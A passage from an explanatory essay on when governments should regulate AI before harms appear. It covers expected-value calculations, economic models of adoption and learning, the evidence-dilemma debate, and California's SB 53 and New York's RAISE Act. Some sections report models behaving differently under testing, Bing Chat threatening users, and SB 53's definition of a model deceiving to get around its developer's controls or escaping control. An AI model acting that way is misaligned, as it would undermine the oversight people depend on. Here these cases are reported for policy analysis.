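| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |

Below a probability of about 2.4%, even a perfect rule against wholly permanent harm costs more than it is worth. Most people who worry about superintelligence would object that 400 is far too low a value for the loss, *L*. If *L* is 40,000, a perfect rule against permanent harm becomes worth having at a probability of about 1 in 4,000. The conclusion then depends on whether the true probability is above or below 1 in 4,000, and nobody can estimate such a small probability well. A ban on a technology that might cure diseases could also cost much more than 10.

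A rule costs less if the government can drop it when it proves unnecessary. Suppose a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it, saves half of *C* whenever the harm turns out not to be real. The threshold for *e* × *r* then halves to about 0.24. A rule that prevents half of the permanent harm now makes sense if at least 47.5% of the harm is permanent, down from 95%.

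### Adding the time a law takes

So far, the calculation has assumed that a government that waits can act as soon as the harm appears, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 30% of the loss is permanent from the start, and that each year without a rule, a fifth of the remaining repairable loss also becomes permanent. If the law takes three years, the permanent share grows to about 64%. A perfect early rule, which was not worth its cost at 30%, is then the better choice, as it is for any delay longer than about 1.3 years. An early rule that prevents only half of the permanent harm is still not worth its cost.

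A law begun today also takes three years. If there is a 30% chance that the harm arrives before the law is in force, and an unfinished bill prevents none of it, even a perfect rule prevents only 70% of the permanent harm on average. That makes *e* × *r* about 0.45, just below the threshold. Slow legislation is therefore a reason to start early, but it also reduces how much harm an early start can prevent.

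A government could also draft the bill now and hold it back. If drafting costs 1 and shortens the delay from three years to six months, the expected total cost is about 9, compared with about 13.3 for waiting unprepared and 10 for adopting a perfect rule today, even if that rule takes effect at once. The draft saves less time if it has to be rewritten to fit the harm that occurs.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

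The worked case assumes that people will learn the truth about the harm. Economists who model AI disagree mainly about how this will happen.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it becomes clearer with time whether a new technology will lead to disaster. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster lowers *p*, the estimated probability that one is coming. If λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, supposing one is coming, *p* falls at the rate λ*p*(1 − *p*).

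A planner who wants the best result for society moves a sector to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected damage. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption begins slowly and speeds up later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability that a disaster is coming and an expected wait of 20 years if it is. They also assume a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

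A better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems, for two reasons. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Fast growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

This result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the damage is larger than the benefits in every sector. Without this assumption, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can justify faster adoption. Another is that the new technology improves at the same rate even when hardly anybody uses it, so sectors that wait lose some output but later get the improved version. If AI developers need revenue from users to pay for research, the losses from waiting would be larger than in the model.

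In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this but require very detailed information. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others adopt it freely. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "regulatory sandbox", a term that has a different meaning in the EU's AI Act.

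Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption about learning and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In this model people discover AI's harms only by using it, and wider use makes a harm more likely to show. There are two periods. Using AI everywhere brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. A regulator who allows full use in the first period learns the truth and can withdraw AI in the second. If *w* is the weight on the second period, the expected payoff is

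*b* − *pd* + *w*(1 − *p*)*b*.

If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the second period has a weight of 0.9, a regulator who could learn nothing from AI's use would allow it only if the probability of harm was below 25%. If the regulator can learn from its use, the limit rises to about 39%. A regulator who puts the probability at 35% would then expect a loss in the first period but accept it in order to find out whether AI is harmful.

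All this assumes that the regulator can withdraw AI. If adoption is permanent, an optimistic regulator adopts AI more slowly. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the probability of harm at 20% would start at about two thirds of full scale. A mildly pessimistic regulator, who puts it at 28% and would otherwise reject AI, would start at about 40% of full scale in the hope that good news will justify more.

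Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" because it needs no deployment. Under lab learning, the prospect of information delays adoption if adoption is permanent and otherwise has no effect. The older theory makes the same assumption. Fisher and Hanemann call it "very important" that learning does not depend on development, and defend this for wild plants because researchers discover the plants' value by studying them, not by clearing their habitat. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, dropped the assumption for genetically modified crops and showed that the usual argument for delay can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

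The right assumption depends on the kind of harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs, buildings and physical products, but considers them weaker when the harm comes from how people respond, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial. Humanoid robots involve both kinds of harm, but a manufacturer can recall a robot, so a limited release is a fairly low-risk way to learn.

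Superintelligence is a harder case for Gans's argument. No superintelligence existed in December 2026, so people could learn about it only from weaker systems and from theory. If the main fear is that people could not switch it off, adoption would be completely irreversible, and discovering the harm through use would come too late to help. Gans was mainly concerned with more familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks.

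### A moving cap on scale

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning, from greater scale and from the passage of time. A side effect may become visible only when the technology has operated at a large scale for long enough. In each period of the model, a company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale back down. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it receives an outsized share of the gains or ignores part of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly how willing the company is, or what the company has learned privately.

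Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on scale that changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company may not exceed the cap but is otherwise free, and it pays no tax while it stays below the cap. The cap rises sooner after good news and stops rising after bad news, but the scale already reached cannot be reduced.

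They prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. If the company knows no more than the regulator, it scales up to the cap and society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stays below the cap, it has either seen something worrying or wants to wait for more information. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, its restraint is good for society too. The proof does not hold for companies that are more cautious than society would like, because a cap cannot make them go faster.

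The moving cap is also provably the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would want to keep following whatever happened in the meantime. This is an advantage for a rule written early, because one government cannot bind the next. The result still holds if slower scaling also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

A government that wanted such a cap would have to define scale, which could mean the computation used in training, the number of users or the tasks a system may do. It would also have to choose the level of the cap, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open. A 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think this proposal was premature, because people had learned a great deal from stronger models and those models had not caused significant harm.

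The second reason is the better one. A precaution against a 5% risk turns out to be unnecessary 19 times out of 20, so the absence of harm is weak evidence about whether the precaution was sensible when it was taken. People did learn from the stronger models, which is evidence for Gans's assumption that people can learn from scaling up, at least for systems of that strength.

### Harm that multiplies

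In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue, without a formal model, that the harm from a government's waiting often multiplies, while the downsides of acting early only add up. They regard AI and its surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small failure can set off others. Many products rely on the same underlying model, so one flaw can appear in all of them, and AI connected to power or water supplies could pass a failure on to other services.

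They use a pandemic as a comparison. Closing borders does the most good at the beginning, when officials know the least about the disease. Later, officials know more, but closing borders may no longer work. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, which is the opposite of what the forest example suggests.

In the worked case, suppose an early rule would prevent a permanent loss of 120. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of harm is above about 7.7%. If the loss doubles with every year of delay, it reaches 960 after three years, and the threshold falls to about 1%. This doubling affects the threshold more than any change in the rule's cost or the permanent share within the ranges considered so far.

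But the doubling is an assumption. Kolt and colleagues say that risks are probably less severe for AI systems in closed settings with few connections, so the argument applies to some uses of AI much more than others. Nobody can measure how fast a harm spreads from a system that does not exist, whereas health officials can measure the spread of a disease within weeks of an outbreak. The costs of early action can also compound, because a rule that even slightly lowers the economy's growth rate costs more every year it stays in force.

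### Where the probability comes from

None of these four approaches calculates the probability that the harm is real. Acemoglu and Lensman took theirs from a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, and doubled it to cover lesser disasters. They call the uncertainty about their parameters huge. Gans leaves the probability as a symbol, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company and the regulator start from the same estimate, and Kolt and colleagues give no probability.

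The probability of harm is the chance that the capability arrives in the period the rule covers, multiplied by the chance that it does serious harm if there is no rule. In the worked case, a 50% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of harm give 5%. AGI forecasts from surveys and prediction platforms provide some evidence for the first number but not the second. For a capability that was still absent in December 2026, there is no record from which to estimate the second. The two numbers may also be connected, since an early arrival would leave less time to make the system safe.

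The OECD notes that waiting can still be worthwhile when nobody knows the probabilities, because people may learn them in the meantime. For superintelligence, they would have to learn them from research on weaker systems, and it is unclear how far those findings would apply.

A government can still use the calculation by working backwards to the probability at which acting early breaks even, which is *C* / (*C* + *erL*). With the numbers above, this is about 7.7% if 60% of the harm would be permanent and an early rule would prevent half of that permanent harm. Advisers who put the probability at 10% and at 40% can support the same rule, because both estimates are above the break-even point. If their estimates are 2% and 20%, on either side of it, they have to settle their disagreement about the risk before they can agree on the rule, and they need some standard for how much evidence is enough.

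## How much evidence should be required before acting

The strong precautionary principle requires developers to prove that a technology is safe, while many opponents of early rules want proof of harm before any rules are made. If nobody has built the AI system yet, a demanding standard of either kind favours the side that does not have to meet it.

### The evidence dilemma

This problem is usually called the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Reports, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the first report (January 2025), Bengio and colleagues wrote that if policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

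Bengio and colleagues ran into the problem themselves. They finished writing their report on 5 December 2024, and before it came out the next month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. On an abstract reasoning test, o3 had made a breakthrough that Bengio and others had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to remember that AI had improved since the experts assessed its risks.

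In the second report (February 2026), Bengio and colleagues saw somewhat more risk in acting early. They wrote that early measures could be harmful as well as ineffective, and that governments could entrench them. They also explained that evidence comes slowly because researchers cannot reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and because developers keep much of what they know private. Slow institutions and competition between companies make the dilemma worse, and would cause problems even if the evidence were good.

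Even reassuring test results can mislead. In one experiment described in the 2026 report, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

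AI companies have already had to decide how much evidence to require before adding safeguards against biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. This low standard of evidence is easier to defend for a safeguard that a company can later relax than for a law that is hard to repeal.

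Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies, and people who disagree about policy worked on both reports. The writers included Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. They disagree mostly about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete.

### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Five days earlier, 17 researchers had published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how such decisions should be made. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, and that legislators who do not clearly understand a risk may do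 more harm than good. Their example was the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, which in their view had no solid evidence behind them.

They expected much more powerful and risky models soon and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests before release and reports of real harm afterwards. They also proposed that researchers and officials write a blueprint setting out which policy response should follow each possible condition, such as a particular ability or a demonstrated harm. People could then agree on a response without agreeing on how likely the condition was.

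Bommasani and colleagues do not define "highly committal" or the standard of evidence. As a result, supporters of a bill cannot tell whether they have met the standard, and opponents can always say that they have not.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will keep missing certain risks. Some of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Bias also comes from what is easy to measure. Researchers can easily find a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people and train them away, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to study and persists.

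New kinds of failure leave no evidence until they happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before exploding on its tenth launch. Those nine successes were weaker evidence of safety than they might seem, because even if every launch had a one in five chance of disaster, there would still be about a 13% chance of nine successes in a row.

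The AI industry also pays for much of the research about AI. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the sources of three anonymous quotations, which come from a doctor testifying to Congress about smoking in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter against SB 1047. The striking resemblance proves little, because calls for more evidence are sometimes justified. A fair comparison would also have to count the cases in which delay turned out well.

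Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who signed *A Path* had undisclosed industry positions, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. A note added in October 2024 mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't make the argument in *A Path* wrong. Industry influence can also distort evidence in the other direction, since a company that sells AI has reasons to exaggerate what its models can do.

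Casper and colleagues treat thin evidence differently depending on the type of rule. They accept that it can be a legitimate reason to postpone a "substantive" rule, which limits what developers may do with AI. But they consider it a reason to adopt a "process" rule, which limits how developers go about their work, for example by making them document their risks. Process rules produce more evidence, and disclosure laws are the main example. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, but called for further study of what developers should disclose and to whom, while Casper and colleagues would legislate first and learn from the results.

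By their own standard, Bommasani and colleagues should accept binding limits if careful studies showed that a model adds substantially to a serious risk. Casper and colleagues would have less reason for urgency if outside researchers got full access to companies' records and found nothing worse than the companies had reported.

### Marginal risk and false alarms

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is more sceptical. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, a statement to a US Senate forum, he complained that people who predict the end of humanity often offer "minimal or no data" (Casado, 2023). In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he argued that governments should not go beyond existing law until they understand AI's "marginal risk" compared with other computer systems (Casado, 2024).

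Bommasani and colleagues also use the term "marginal risk", but they mean any additional risk compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Casado means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did. If an AI system made familiar kinds of cyberattack ten times cheaper, Bommasani and colleagues would count that as marginal risk, but Casado might not, because police and companies already deal with such attacks.

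Casado cites past false alarms as evidence. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but much stronger models had since been in use for years, and he wrote that they had minimal effects on security threats. Others warned that faked videos would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. He also thinks existing law covers more than people assume, because every new computer system is subject to rules that governments have built up over decades.

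A false alarm about GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, is weak evidence about the dangers of models that can. The precaution also had little downside, since OpenAI held back the full model for only about nine months. But repeated false alarms are a good reason to give less weight to the next warning from the same people, unless they can explain what has changed.

Casado's remark about minimal effects on cybersecurity was reasonable in 2024 but out of date by December 2026. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, and that an AI agent in one competition had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues were still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Casado's remark about elections needs separate evidence, because the 2026 report found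 that people had used AI for manipulation, but not yet widely.

Marginal risk is also hard to apply to future systems. Casper and colleagues note that forecasts of it will always be somewhat speculative. A government that insists on measuring the added risk before it acts has in effect decided to wait until the system exists. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made a similar point about the many calls for evidence-based policy in 2024. Many of these calls came from people sceptical of catastrophic risk, and their unstated conclusion was that policy should leave such risks alone until people know more.

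Fortune (2024) quotes Casado, himself a venture capitalist, as saying that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and "should be a voice" but should not drive the conversation. He hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers instead.

Casado and his critics also draw on different kinds of evidence. In *AI Safety Regulations*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he and the host spent an hour discussing how to form expectations about AI before turning to policy. The host said that he reasoned mainly from what current systems can do and how they work, while Casado relied more on historical examples and the complexity of the world. A laboratory demonstration of a dangerous ability should therefore persuade the host more than Casado, who would probably want to see real damage that existing law had failed to contain. The host should become less worried if abilities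 that look dangerous in the laboratory keep failing to cause damage outside it.

### Resilience, and problems that cannot wait

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor called estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful", because nobody has past data against which to calibrate an estimate. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" proposes an alternative approach to policy. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

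Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. Stronger defences against cyberattacks would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands in case superintelligence is coming concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If the forecast is wrong, that policy will have made society more fragile without any benefit.

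A government that declines to estimate the probability of irrecoverable harm must still choose a policy. If it adopts only resilience measures, it is acting as if that probability were too low to justify anything more. Resilience also requires people to survive the harm and have time to recover.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubt that there will be enough time. They argue that AI able to do research would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They imagine the years since 1925 running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human institutions would not speed up to match. The US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer vaccine for COVID-19 almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' public notice before such a meeting.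 At ten times the pace, those 15 days would contain as much change as 150 days do now.

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only one problem needs solving in advance, which is making the AI do what people intend. It could then help with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree and suggest a test for what people can leave to later AI systems. By their test, a problem cannot wait if any of these is true:

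1. It arises before a trustworthy superintelligence is available to help.
2. The opportunity to solve it closes early. Early decisions set precedents and institutions take years to reform. People may also agree to share power only while they do not know who will end up with it.
3. Work done now would make superintelligent help arrive sooner, improve it, or change who has access to it.

An agreement to share power after AGI is urgent under the second condition, even though AGI by their definition may be years away. Removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI is urgent under the third. Superintelligence still doesn't exist as of December 2026, and preparation that only makes sense alongside it could be wasted. Making government agencies faster would be useful either way, and Narayanan and Kapoor could support it as a way to build resilience.

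Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about how fast change will come, which people can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to revise their view if hospitals, banks and power companies handed dangerous decisions to AI within a few years of it becoming able to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse would lose their main premise if technology still advanced at its old rate once AI was doing most of the world's research.

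### Google DeepMind's rule

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind chooses which risks to work on before there is clear evidence of them. They first consider how severe a risk is. For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches what goes wrong and tightens the safeguards accordingly, because rules written too early can reduce the benefits without reducing the harm. Their example is the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

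Like Gans's learning through use, this approach comes too late when the harm could significantly damage humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out by calculation.

Shah and colleagues work only on severe risks where they can foresee how the necessary ability might arise, roughly within the next several increases in the scale of AI development. This covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including AI that does AI research much as people do. They defer new risks from superintelligence, systems that edit their own internal parameters, and "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it forms new concepts while in use. Safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how an ability will come about, and some of these worries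 may turn out to be unfounded.

Waiting to act is safe only if AI's general abilities do not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, an assumption Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. Progress could still be fast in calendar time under this assumption, and they expect that AI may speed up its own development. In that case, they would also use AI to speed up safety research.

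Governments should be careful about copying the rule, because a legislature cannot speed up as a company can. Suppose a company can foresee a dangerous ability three generations of models ahead. If each generation takes a year, a government has three years to pass a law. If automated research shortens each generation to four months, the government has only one year, even though the company still sees continuous progress.

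The rule also depends on recognising when a deferred risk has come closer. One reason Shah and colleagues gave for deferring work on goal drift was that AI was weak at learning new skills while in use. They cited ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning test meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. But o3 had made its breakthrough on that test a few months earlier. The result came sooner than many experts had expected, though it did not show that goal drift was near.

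MacAskill and Moorhouse would probably object that DeepMind's rule depends only on whether people can foresee an ability, not on whether an opportunity will close in the meantime. A large jump in ability from a small increase in computing power would be strong evidence against deferral. If developers instead kept correctly predicting dangerous abilities several generations ahead, critics would have much less reason to object to deferral.

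### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued first for a cautious approach and later for a more forceful one. He explains the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

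Anthropic and many other advocates of safety therefore supported measures to preserve options, prepare for a faster response or show more clearly what was coming. These included chip export controls, data on AI's effects on jobs, and laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. The reasoning resembles the economic concept of option value, but Amodei also gives a political reason. Most policymakers and companies saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and these modest measures "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's earlier position is therefore only partly evidence that waiting was the best policy.

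Amodei says the evidence changed in 2026, above all with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he considers a risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wants the law to treat the most advanced models somewhat like aircraft. Under his proposal, models above a computing threshold would have to undergo independent testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed it to be unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism.

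The evidence is uneven across these four areas. For cyberattacks, Amodei can point to an existing model, but he writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control. A strict reading of *A Path* might therefore support binding rules for cyberattacks and more research on the rest. The proposal partly addresses this concern by requiring the government to have evidence about a particular model before blocking it. Congress would only have to decide that the four risks are worth testing for.

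Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Much of Amodei's case does rest on his own company's model. If independent testers confirmed what the model can do and showed that weaker models cannot do it, there would be much less reason to suspect marketing.

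Amodei says he would consider harsher measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, but he does not say which test result would show this. For now, he thinks governments should write rules for emerging dangers and prepare to respond faster to new ones. His case for going beyond disclosure would be weaker if Mythos Preview and similar models spread widely and defenders kept successful attacks from rising.

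### Imagined futures and present harms

Philosophers had a version of this argument before modern AI. In "If and Then" (2007), Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists of nanotechnology and human enhancement for treating imagined futures as present problems. They would begin with a legitimate conditional, such as that if people could ever stop ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But they then tend to drop the condition, until anyone who doubts that the research will succeed seems complicit in murder. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which is scarce, on problems that may never arise.

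The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose a disaster requires that superintelligence arrives within 20 years, that its developers fail to control it, and that nobody can correct the failure. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the disaster has a 12.5% chance. Someone who discusses only the last step may treat the disaster as 50% likely. But 12.5% is still a large probability for a disaster, so correcting the mistake does not justify ignoring the scenario.

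Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann and similar critics in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008). She argued that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, the value of thinking about a question matters more than how speculative it is, so a remote possibility can deserve more attention than a likely one if a great deal depends on it. Her standard is hard to apply because estimates of what is at stake in an unlikely future are themselves speculative.

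Nordmann and Roache disagree partly about values, so evidence can settle only part of their dispute. Nordmann's objection weakens when imagined abilities arrive while people are still debating them, as several AI abilities have. Roache would have to limit her claim if attention to remote scenarios proved to displace more valuable work.

Some critics of AI policy believe that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much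 various risks worried them.

Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one kind of risk displaces worry about the other.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. They measured people's opinions shortly after they had read some headlines, and a citizen can worry about two problems more easily than a committee with limited hearing time can address both. To show distraction, critics would need records from legislatures, regulators or research funders in which work on present harms fell as attention to future ones rose. If both rose together, the critics would have to give up most of their claim.

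## Rules designed to produce evidence

People who disagree about how much evidence a government needs can still agree on rules that would produce more of it. Both *A Path* and its critics, Casper and colleagues, called for more transparency from AI developers. A duty to test models, publish the results and report accidents is a fairly small burden if the feared capability never comes, and should help officials learn of it sooner if it does.

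The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of what a warning is worth. In it, a harm with a 5% probability and a loss of 400 became harder to repair during the three years a law takes. A reporting rule that lets legislators start one year sooner lowers the expected loss by about 1.8, and one that lets them start two years sooner lowers it by about 4. The full rule cost 10, so a reporting rule that gives one year's warning is worth having if it costs less than about 18% of that. If there is an even chance that legislators act on the warning, the warning is worth half as much.

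### The California Report

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment how California should govern generative AI. Their working group published its report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls its approach "trust but verify". Rishi Bommasani had also worked on *A Path*, and both Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan reviewed the draft. The working group took no position on any bill.

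In medicine, officials can often wait for randomised trials, but there is not yet a rigorous science of testing AI. The working group therefore accepts simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, as evidence alongside observed harm. Martin Casado would probably object that this again lets speculation count as evidence. The working group answers that early choices are hard to undo, as the history of the internet shows, so a government that waits for observed harm may have fewer options left.

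The report finds the industry opaque about its data, its security, its tests before release and the effects of its products. It recommends that developers publish this information to a clear standard and that outsiders check it. The law would protect employees who report dangers and, through "safe harbors", independent evaluators. After release, developers or users would report harmful events to the government, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome.

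These reports would also help settle whether existing law covers as much as Casado thinks. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing agencies could deal with some of the reported problems without new powers, and that other reports would show where no agency has the authority to act. But the eight principles do not specify how much evidence should move a government from requiring disclosure to imposing limits, so the main disagreement over *A Path* remains.

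### From measurement to penalty under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the act adopts key elements of the working group's report. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above a compute threshold.

A large developer first has to write and publish a safety framework explaining how it tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which results it would consider dangerous, and what it would do about them. The statute defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The company chooses its own tests and danger levels but must then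 follow its framework. Two companies can therefore measure the same ability in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

When the company releases a new model, it publishes a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. This second duty matters most for capabilities that do not exist yet, because a new capability will probably appear inside a company months before the public sees it.

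The developer must report certain incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if somebody could die imminently, according to Mondaq's comparison of the two states' laws. These incidents are narrowly defined. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts even without injury, but only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

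SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. This helps check the earlier steps, since an employee may know that a published assessment left something out. Outside testing is the weakest step, because developers must disclose what part outside evaluators played but do not have to use any.

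The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2%, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. The state can penalise a company that conceals a danger or breaks its own framework, but SB 53 does not let it stop the release of a model whose dangers the company has honestly reported. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and that smaller developers might require additional legislation later.

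### New York's version

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York has partly followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

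| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published documents | Safety framework, transparency reports | Safety plan, transparency reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
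| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |

Earlier drafts of New York's law included outside audits and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text drops both and lowers the fines. New York will still learn of incidents sooner than California, but it has fewer ways to find out about those a company does not disclose.

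New York has the stronger arrangement for reading the reports. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from large developers, will administer the act. The office can also write detailed rules, so it could respond to an unexpected capability without waiting for the legislature. Opponents of early regulation could fairly object that the same power could make a cheap reporting law expensive. Nobody yet knows how the office will use this power, because the act was not in force in December 2026.

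### The White House Accord

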